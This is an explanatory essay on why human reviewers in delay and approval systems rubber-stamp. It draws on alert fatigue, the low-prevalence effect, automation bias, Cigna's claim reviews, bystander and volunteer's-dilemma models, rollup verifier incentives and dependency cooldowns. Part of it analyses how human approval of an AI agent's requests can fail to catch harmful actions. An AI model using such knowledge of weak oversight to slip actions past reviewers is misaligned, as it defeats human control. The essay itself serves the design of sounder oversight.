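The number of full notices that companies filed fell from 413 in fiscal year 2018 to 202 in 2019, when the EPA also introduced new fees. The fees and the slow reviews may both have discouraged companies from filing. The shorter queue may not be good news if companies have given up on useful chemicals.

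Overload is easier to see in an opt-in system, where companies complain about late reviews, auditors count them, and Congress holds hearings. An overloaded opt-out system can have no backlog, because every unread item is approved when its time runs out.

But that visibility also puts pressure on reviewers to approve chemicals. When a chemical is delayed, its company asks about it every week, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to the reviewer. Internal complaints at the EPA alleged that managers were putting the 90-day deadline ahead of safety, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*. The agency's inspector general investigated and reported that reviews were inconsistent and that there were too few resources to ensure the process worked as intended.

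The quickest way to clear an opt-in queue is to approve everything in it, which is rubber-stamping. An agency can also work through a queue quickly without doing that. In 2017, the EPA completed even more notices than in 2019 and allowed only 16% without restrictions. So the jump in unrestricted approvals in 2019, when the EPA also completed many more notices than the year before, isn't enough to show rubber-stamping. To tell whether those approvals were careless, someone would have to reopen the files and check whether the reviewers missed risks they could have found.

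## Why do reviewers who are present still approve almost everything?

A reviewer can open every item on time and still approve harmful ones. Research in hospitals and laboratories suggests four reasons: people get used to warnings that keep appearing, overlook things they rarely find, rely too much on a computer's recommendation, and hurry to clear a queue. These often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Sometimes a high approval rate is correct because nearly all the items deserved approval.

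### Getting used to warnings

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. It leads to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software checks each drug a doctor orders against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

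Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For example, a doctor may already plan to monitor the patient, or know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

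*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years the software produced 24,849 alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of them. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and checked eight random overrides from each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. Of the other 158 overrides, 34 put patients at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal, and 26 risked damage to the heart.

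A clinician who dismissed every alert unread would also score 68% if 68% of the alerts were unnecessary, so the score doesn't show that these clinicians read the alerts and usually made good decisions. To show that the clinicians could tell necessary alerts from unnecessary ones, the researchers would also have to check the accepted alerts and find that well over 32% of them were necessary.

"Alert fatigue" can also mean either becoming desensitized to an alert seen many times or being overloaded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health records to test both explanations in clinicians. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them in one visit, and when more of them were repeats about the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it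 should have if exposure alone had dulled their attention. This suggests that removing repeats and low-value alerts would help more than changing the look of familiar ones.

But people don't ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. For Chrome's SSL warnings, the figure was 70%, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

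Most users stopped at a malware warning, even though browser warnings are familiar and annoying. Users probably clicked through SSL warnings more often partly because of false alarms, since a harmless website with a badly configured certificate can trigger the same warning as an attack. The gap between the browsers may come from how the warnings are designed or from who uses each browser. Either way, habituation varies too much to excuse a review system in which people ignore nearly everything.

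### Overlooking what is rare

People who are paying full attention can still miss something because it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues tested this with a mock baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are often even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

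The extra misses could mean that people see less well when targets are rare, or that they need more convincing before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of targets a person reports and F the share of harmless images the person wrongly reports, and let z convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to report one:

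d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change, but they required more evidence before reporting one.

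This reluctance can be reasonable for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of harmful items, as in Wolfe's easier condition, and also wrongly stops 7% of harmless ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to stop items, so that misses rise to 30% while sensitivity stays the same, the formulas imply that wrongful stops fall to about 0.8%. In a queue of 1,000 items with 10 harmful ones, total mistakes fall from 70 to about 11.

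But misses also rise, from 0.7 to 3 per 1,000 items, and a miss is usually the worse mistake. With these numbers, the change does more harm than good if a miss is more than 27 times as harmful as a needless stop. As in the EPA's chemical reviews, however, reviewers hear complaints about needless stops much sooner than they hear about misses, so experience pushes them towards approving too much.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because each correct "nothing there" confirmed that targets were rare. Most reviewers outside a laboratory don't get such quick feedback, so the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which is a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

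Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers showed it too.

Extra time may not help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other research in which a forced delay reduced the shift, so the evidence on delays is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still calls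 the effect stubborn. That is one reason for interest in seeded tests, which place harmless fake threats among real items.

All of these experiments involve looking at pictures. A screener can only look harder at a blurry shape, whereas someone reading a proposal's code can look up an unfamiliar address and find out what it does. But the reader still has to decide when something looks odd enough to investigate, and after 500 harmless proposals that threshold will probably be high.

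### Relying on the computer

Many reviewers see a software recommendation before they decide. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey review research on two resulting problems. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little to catch its failures, while automation bias is relying on its recommendation instead of examining the case oneself. A biased reviewer may follow bad advice or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

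Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh shows how strong the effect can be. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

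Checking a dependable tool less often is sensible up to a point, because it frees time for other work. But people also learn to stop looking when a tool performs steadily, which leaves them unprepared when it fails. The finding about competing tasks is a problem for most delay windows, because a DAO member or software engineer typically reviews pending actions between other duties, much like the volunteers who were also flying the plane.

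### Clearing the queue at Cigna

The health insurer Cigna gave its doctors automated recommendations and a very large queue of claims to review. Its process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis," compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can approve a denial. The doctor's signature is supposed to prevent wrongful denials.

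In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and a doctor who used to work there estimated that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors together would have spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At the average speed, that would have taken about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. Spending even one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. With that many claims, even a conscientious doctor could not have read the files.

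Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A doctor who slowed down to read each case would have looked unproductive, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that doctors received credit on the scorecard for catching a wrongful denial.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) repeated in July that the coverage was inaccurate. The Cigna Group says in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The company also says that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that doctors have no incentive to deny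 claims.

In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The 94% figure shows that PxDx doesn't reject most claims, but it tells us nothing about the doctors' review, because the claims it counts never reached a doctor. Cigna's description of what the doctors looked at is more relevant. A doctor can quickly confirm that two codes don't match, and a list of codes might fit on one screen. But the software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who only repeats the comparison can catch little besides a software error. The doctor would need the patient's file to find a test that was justified for a reason missing from the list.

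Nick van Terheyden's claim was of this kind. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't establish how often this happened. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistakes would never have been discovered.

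Patients sued in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some claims and let others proceed. The judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the figure is correct. The case was still undecided in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed schedule, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

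Cigna's doctors had a computer's recommendation, a large queue and a monthly count, so we can't tell from their case what effect the queue had on its own. There is less research on this than on the other causes. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a set of interviews published in February 2026, clinicians blamed time pressure and information overload. They described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. But Ancker and colleagues found no link between clinicians' workload and how often they accepted alerts. Overall workload may matter less than the number of alerts in a single visit, or the clinicians in that study may all have had workloads far below 121,000 claims in two months.

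### Why most alarms are false

A natural response to an overloaded queue is to have software pick out the suspicious items. This can save a great deal of reading, but when harmful items are rare, most of what the software flags will be harmless. Suppose 10,000 actions are pending and 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

True alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9

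False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4.3%

About 22 of every 23 alarms from the detector are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more alarms than the harmful actions do.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
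| None | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Detector catches every harmful action | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 harmful actions instead of 10 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Catching the last harmful action hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms by nine-tenths raises that share to nearly one in three. Developers who compete to catch the most threats can therefore make a detector harder to use if each extra catch brings many more false alarms.

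A reviewer who dismissed all 209 alarms unread would be right about 96% of the time. Reviewers can learn from experience that dismissing an alarm is usually right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) describes how false alerts in hospitals can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook the real ones too.

The detector still helps by raising prevalence from 0.1% in the whole queue to 4.3% among the flagged items and cutting the reading by 98%. But 4.3% is low. Most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and participants in them were much more willing to say that nothing was there. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful actions among the flagged items, as in Wolfe's harder condition, they stop 6.3 of the original 10. The detector missed one of the 10, which is among the 9,791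 unflagged actions that a reviewer who trusts the detector will never open.

### How to tell careful approval from rubber-stamping

As with mergers and drug trials, we can't judge how careful reviewers are from their approval rate alone. In the same example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 9 of them and wrongly stops 0.5% of the harmless ones stops 59 in total and approves 99.4%. A careless reviewer who rejects 59 actions at random also approves 99.4%, but will probably catch none of the harmful ones. So when people approve almost all of an AI agent's requests, we can't tell from that rate alone whether they are reviewing them carefully.

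In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in a review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of alerts about drug allergies and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Someone who saw only the override rates could not have known that the allergy alerts mostly needed to be reduced in number, while clinicians were ignoring kidney alerts that were usually right.

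*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, advises managers to track how long people take to respond, the reasons they give, and what happens to patients afterwards, rather than relying only on a single override rate. Other kinds of review could use much the same evidence.

Review time is the easiest measure to record, but it is more useful for detecting bad review than for confirming good review. Nobody can read a 17-instruction payload in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent nine of them on something else. Averages can also mislead, since Cigna's doctors could have averaged 1.2 seconds by spending a minute on one claim in 100 and 0.6 seconds on each of the others. That would be a quick sort followed by some real review, which is better than signing every batch unread. The spread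 of times would distinguish the two, because a careful reviewer should take longer over long or unusual items, while someone who is rubber-stamping will spend about the same time on everything.

Questions are evidence of attention that is harder to fake. A reviewer who asks why a payment goes to a new address must have noticed the address. Comments on particular lines are similar evidence. But if a manager starts counting questions, reviewers will ask more of them, including pointless ones. Some items are also so clear that a good reviewer has nothing to ask.

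The catch rate, the share of harmful items that reviewers stop, is the most direct evidence but also the hardest to get, because someone has to know which items were harmful. An auditor can look for missed harm by rereading a random sample of approved items, but this works badly when harm is rare. If a rubber-stamper approved all 10,000 actions in the example, an auditor who reread 300 of them would have only a 26% chance of finding any of the 10 harmful ones. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to reread about 2,600.

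Rereading a random sample of decisions works much better when mistakes are more common. If 5% of Cigna's denials were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrongful ones, enough for an independent doctor with access to the files to see a problem. Appeals are a poorer guide, because Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

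Even a good record is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill when there were few harmful items to catch. For a reviewer who stopped 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. An organization that sees only a few real threats a year would need many years to learn how well its reviewers catch them, unless it also plants harmless test threats.

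## Does it help to let more people object?

When one reviewer misses too much, letting more people object helps a lot if they act independently. If each of ten watchers has a 20% chance of stopping a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is 89%. But people who know that others are watching may each do less, and then the extra watchers can add little or nothing.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

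The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began studying bystanders after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account, but the experiments it prompted are still standard. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), each participant sat alone in a room and talked with others over an intercom. Then one of the others, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure.

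In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85% of participants who thought nobody else was listening went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31% among those who thought there were four others. Darley and Latané attributed this drop to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

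The victim, however, needs only one person to act. If N people each act independently with probability p, the chance that somebody helps is:

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With Darley and Latané's figures, the victim's chance of getting help is 85% with one listener, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). Each listener's likelihood of helping fell by more than half, but the victim's chance hardly changed. These three results are so close partly by luck, because only 13 people took part in each of the smallest and largest conditions. If each of the five listeners had been 50% likely to help, the victim's chance would have risen to 97%.

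In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, when the bystanders knew each other, and when the others were real participants instead of passive actors or people present only virtually. DAO members are mostly strangers who meet online, so they may be more prone to the effect than people in a street.

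Greater danger can make people much more likely to help when someone else is present. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes an experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people each act independently 6% of the time, the victim has a 12% chance of help, compared with 50% from one person alone. If they each act 40% of the time, her chance is 64%, compared with 44% from one person alone. A pending proposal rarely looks like an emergency, even when it is one, so the figures for the small man may be the better comparison.

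Outside the laboratory, people help more often than the Genovese story suggests. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so victims usually got help even though roughly three-quarters of those present did nothing.

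Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). If the chance started at 90.9%, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 96%. This is a correlation, and bigger crowds may gather at conflicts that are easier to calm. The definition of intervening was also broad and included calming gestures. Earlier studies reported much lower rates. In one based on police files, bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents, although written records probably miss many small interventions.

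A street fight attracts more attention than a queue of proposals. Philpot and colleagues counted attentive bystanders, so their results concern what people do after noticing a problem. They also cite a reanalysis by Stalder, who found that larger groups gave more help even when the bystanders were in separate places and merely knew of one another. This is closer to DAO members' situation, but those bystanders also knew something was wrong.

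### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled diffusion of responsibility as a game. Suppose N people know about a harmful action and any one of them can stop it. Whoever stops it loses c in time or trouble, and each of the N people gains b. Since b is larger than c, each person would rather act than let the harm happen, but would most like someone else to act.

A person who acts ends up with b − c for certain. A person who abstains gets b if anyone else acts and nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance that each person abstains. The N − 1 others all abstain with probability q^(N−1), so abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same q, the two choices must be worth the same. Otherwise everyone would switch to the better one, which would then stop being better. Therefore:

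b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts when all N people abstain, which has probability q^N:

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the result when acting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, so c/b = 0.1.

| Watchers | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 9.5% |

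In this game, adding watchers makes failure more likely, although its probability never exceeds c/b, which is 10% here. The watchers don't benefit from sharing the work either. Acting and abstaining are worth the same in equilibrium, so each person's average payoff is b − c, the same as if they always acted.

The result depends on everyone having the same benefit b and cost c, having already noticed and understood the action, and knowing how many others have too. They must also decide at the same time, without talking, and one objection must be enough. Real watchers can often wait to see whether someone else objects, or ask on a forum. Some have so little at stake that b is smaller than c. A depositor with $20 in a vault has no selfish reason to spend an hour reading a payload, so giving a thousand such depositors a veto would not help.

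The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and everyone else abstains. These never fail, but the group has to agree on who that person is, for example by appointing a vetoer. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that unequal groups can also solve the problem, presumably because the person with the most to gain or the least to lose is the obvious one to act. But the game only describes people who have noticed the proposal. Term Finance's largest depositor, who held nearly all of one vault, was an obvious candidate and still did nothing in time.

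### Do larger groups really fail more often?

Laboratory tests support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017, *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But Kopányi-Peuker (2018, *Yes, I'll do it*) ran a larger experiment in which people played once in groups of 3 to about 100, and the volunteering rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, although in equilibrium it should do so in all of them.

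The prediction that larger groups fail more often is also very sensitive to small changes in how often each person acts. In equilibrium, each person in a group of 50 acts 4.6% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 9.5%. If each person acts 10% of the time instead, that chance drops to 0.5%. If each acts 1% of the time, it rises to 61%. People in experiments have tended to volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts, which alone could make large groups safer than small ones.

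*Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that the prediction lacks empirical support and proposes a different model of how people choose. In its simplest version, a person tries acting and abstaining once each and adopts whichever turned out better. Abstaining turns out worse only if nobody else acts when the person tries it, so the probability p of volunteering satisfies p = (1 − p)^(N−1). The chance that nobody acts is then 25% for two people, 20% for five and about 5% for 50, so larger groups do better. Diekmann's formula gives much lower failure rates for small groups, but its rates rise with group size.

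On this evidence, each person in a larger group is probably less likely to object, but the chance that someone objects probably doesn't fall. Adding people is still unlikely to bring the large gains that independent watchers would.

### Two people checking the same machine

The watchers described so far all knew that something was wrong. Having a partner can also make people check less for problems. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group.

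Cymek (2018) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye*. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, and either did the monitoring alone or shared it with a partner. Some of those with a partner expected only the team's performance to count, while others expected feedback on their own. The main lesson is that two people catch no more than one if both neglect the monitoring.

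Earlier laboratory work on the same kind of task found that people cross-checked so much less when they had a partner that the pair made no more checks than one person working alone.

Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of an automated system's failures. Two people who stayed equally careful and missed failures independently would catch 96%. If having a partner lowers each person's catch rate to 55%, the pair catches only about 80% (1 − 0.45²), so the organization pays two people to catch what one would catch alone. The pair may catch even fewer if they tend to miss the same failures.

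People can also loaf when their partner is a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues had 42 people, according to BPS, look for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that those working with the robot found fewer defects, even though the task lasted only about 90 minutes. The researchers expect more loafing in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They add that participants were probably more careful than usual because they knew the researchers were watching.

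One possible remedy is to record each person's checks separately, since loafing is easier when nobody can tell who did the work. Another is to give each person a different part to check. The FDA does this when it divides a file among specialists, and merger agencies do something similar when they decide which agency will investigate a deal.

### Why would anyone check an honest rollup?

Optimistic rollups seem ideal for letting many people object. A rollup makes transactions cheaper by processing them away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and posting the results there. The results stand unless someone proves them wrong during a challenge period, usually seven days. Participants called validators can check a result objectively by redoing the computation, and one honest validator is enough to defeat a false claim.

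*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* explains that the seven-day period is meant to protect against an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum to keep challenges off it. Most of that time is there to let an honest validator get a challenge through rather than to allow for checking, and a long window does nothing to make anyone check.

Validators pay for every check but earn money only when they catch a false claim. If they always check, nobody will cheat, so they have no reason to keep paying for checks. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. This is called the verifier's dilemma, a term that Truebit, a blockchain company, traces to a 2015 paper by Loi Luu, Truebit founder Jason Teutsch and two others. A forum post titled *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* summarizes the argument of Felten, a computer scientist at the rollup company Offchain Labs, with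 the example of paying police per crime solved, which would leave no police.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, work out how often people would cheat and check if they cared only about money. Let C be the cost of a check and R the deposit that a cheat loses to the person who catches them. Let L be what the checker loses if a false claim gets through, and U what the cheat gains. The checker is indifferent between checking and not checking when the chance that a claim is false is:

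π = C ÷ (R + L)

The cheat is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the chance that someone checks is:

α = U ÷ (R + U)

In their example, a check costs $1, the rollup holds $1 billion, the cheat's deposit is $1 million and the checker's is $100,000. About one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time, so about 0.9 claims in a billion are false and go undetected.

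Adding validators does not raise the chance that at least one of them checks. That chance depends only on the cheat's incentives, so it stays at 99.9%. With twelve validators, each one checks only 44% of the time. They have to share the reward, so false claims must become more common before checking is worth the cost. In the example, the share of false claims rises almost fourfold, to 3.4 in a million, and the share that are false and undetected rises to about 3.4 in a billion. The paper gives a failure rate a thousand times higher, apparently because it multiplies by the chance that someone checks instead of the chance that no one does.

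In this model, raising the reward for catching a cheat makes people check slightly less often, because it discourages cheating and so leaves less to catch. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than in the model, because some validators care about their reputation or simply want to help. They also accept that a rollup may need more than one checker in case one goes offline. But the model is a good reason to doubt that offering a bounty and letting anyone check will produce steady checking.

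### Attention challenges

The alternative is to reward people for checking, whether or not they find anything. An attention challenge does this by requiring validators to prove, at unpredictable times, that they did the computation. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, a validator occasionally has to post a result to the blockchain, but can find out whether a post is due only by doing the whole computation. Validators who respond correctly earn enough to cover the checks they made between posts.

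Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designed a version based on penalties:

1. The party running the rollup posts a short code, called a state root, that summarizes the new state of every account.
2. A program on the main blockchain decides at random whether to hold a test, and picks one validator.
3. That validator has a limited time to submit the two codes that combine to make the state root. A validator who has processed the transactions already has them.
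4. A correct answer passes. Silence costs the validator part of their deposit. A wrong answer starts a formal dispute, because either the validator or the original claim must be mistaken.

A validator has a financial reason to check every claim if the chance of being tested on it, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a check. With a $1 check and a $1,000 penalty, each validator must expect to be tested on at least one claim in 1,000. Each test picks only one validator, so with twelve validators, 1.2% of claims would need tests. Lee concludes that penalties below $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of claims can be enough, depending on the cost of checking and the number of validators.

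Attention challenges give each additional validator a reason to check, because validators are tested individually and another's diligence doesn't protect them from a penalty. Under a bounty, they can rely on one another. But validators facing attention challenges could still copy the answer from someone who did the work, so twelve correct responses might reflect only one real check. Lee's results also come from a model, and existing rollups had no such mechanism when Lee wrote the paper.

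People who review proposals are harder to test, because no short code proves that someone understood a payload. Mamageishvili and Felten mention another method that carries over more easily, in which the system's designer posts deliberate false claims often enough that validators always have a reason to check. In their example, a rate slightly above one in 1.1 million would be enough, because the reward for each catch is so large. Human reviewers who earn no million-dollar reward would need these seeded tests far more often.

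### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Software developers use a delay in which early users can be accidental watchers. Most programs rely on packages, pieces of code that other people publish and update. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that using an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, means implicitly trusting 79 packages from other people. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and automated tools may install it within hours. In March 2026, an attacker did this to axios, a widely used JavaScript package.

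A dependency cooldown is a rule that makes a user's software wait a set time before installing a new release. The hope is that someone will find any malware and get the release removed before the wait ends. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a post in which William Woodruff promoted the idea. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week.

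A later study with more data, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

Few projects used cooldowns at first, but they are quickly becoming normal. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. Only 135 of them (9%) turned on its cooldown in the first ten months, and most of those chose seven days. In July 2026, SC Media reported that Dependabot now waits three days by default (*GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against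 supply-chain attacks*, 2026). npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other tools also have cooldowns (Nesbitt, *Package Manager Trends*, 2026), and Cargo, Rust's package manager, will add an optional one (Gooding, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, 2026).

That makes Paterson's objection to cooldowns, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, more pressing. Paterson argues that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waits, nobody is left to do this, and the attack may just happen a week later. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, adds that the record of quick discoveries comes from a time when many people update immediately, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped.

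The usual reply is that security companies download new releases and scan them automatically, whether or not any user has installed them. Maintainers may also notice a release they didn't publish. Paterson accepts part of this and describes giving scanners more time as one of the easier improvements available.

The reply is right if scanners and maintainers make enough of the discoveries. Suppose malware currently has a constant chance per hour of being found, with a median time to discovery of 3.1 hours, and then every user starts to wait. The table shows how much malware would still be undetected after the cooldown, depending on the share of the current discovery rate that comes from people and tools that don't need early users.

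| Share of discovery that doesn't need early users | Still undetected after 3 days | Still undetected after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | 69% |

Even if early users now account for 90% of the rate of discovery, a seven-day cooldown would stop nearly everything, while a three-day cooldown would be much less reliable. If their share is 99%, neither would help much. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, though knowing it would largely settle the argument. The table is also too optimistic about well-hidden malware. If the chance of discovery were constant, we would expect fewer than one of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases to last a day, but at least four did.

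An early user helped expose the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024. As insanitybit notes, it was found after five weeks because a system was running more slowly than expected. A scanner could easily miss code that someone had spent years preparing to hide. Malware authors also adapt to scanners, and *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* sorts their evasion methods into eight categories.

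Users don't want to wait a week for an urgent security fix, so Dependabot and two other tools can lift the cooldown when someone publishes a warning about a vulnerability. insanitybit argues that an attacker could exploit this by reporting a flaw in the old version so that people rush to install the malicious new one.

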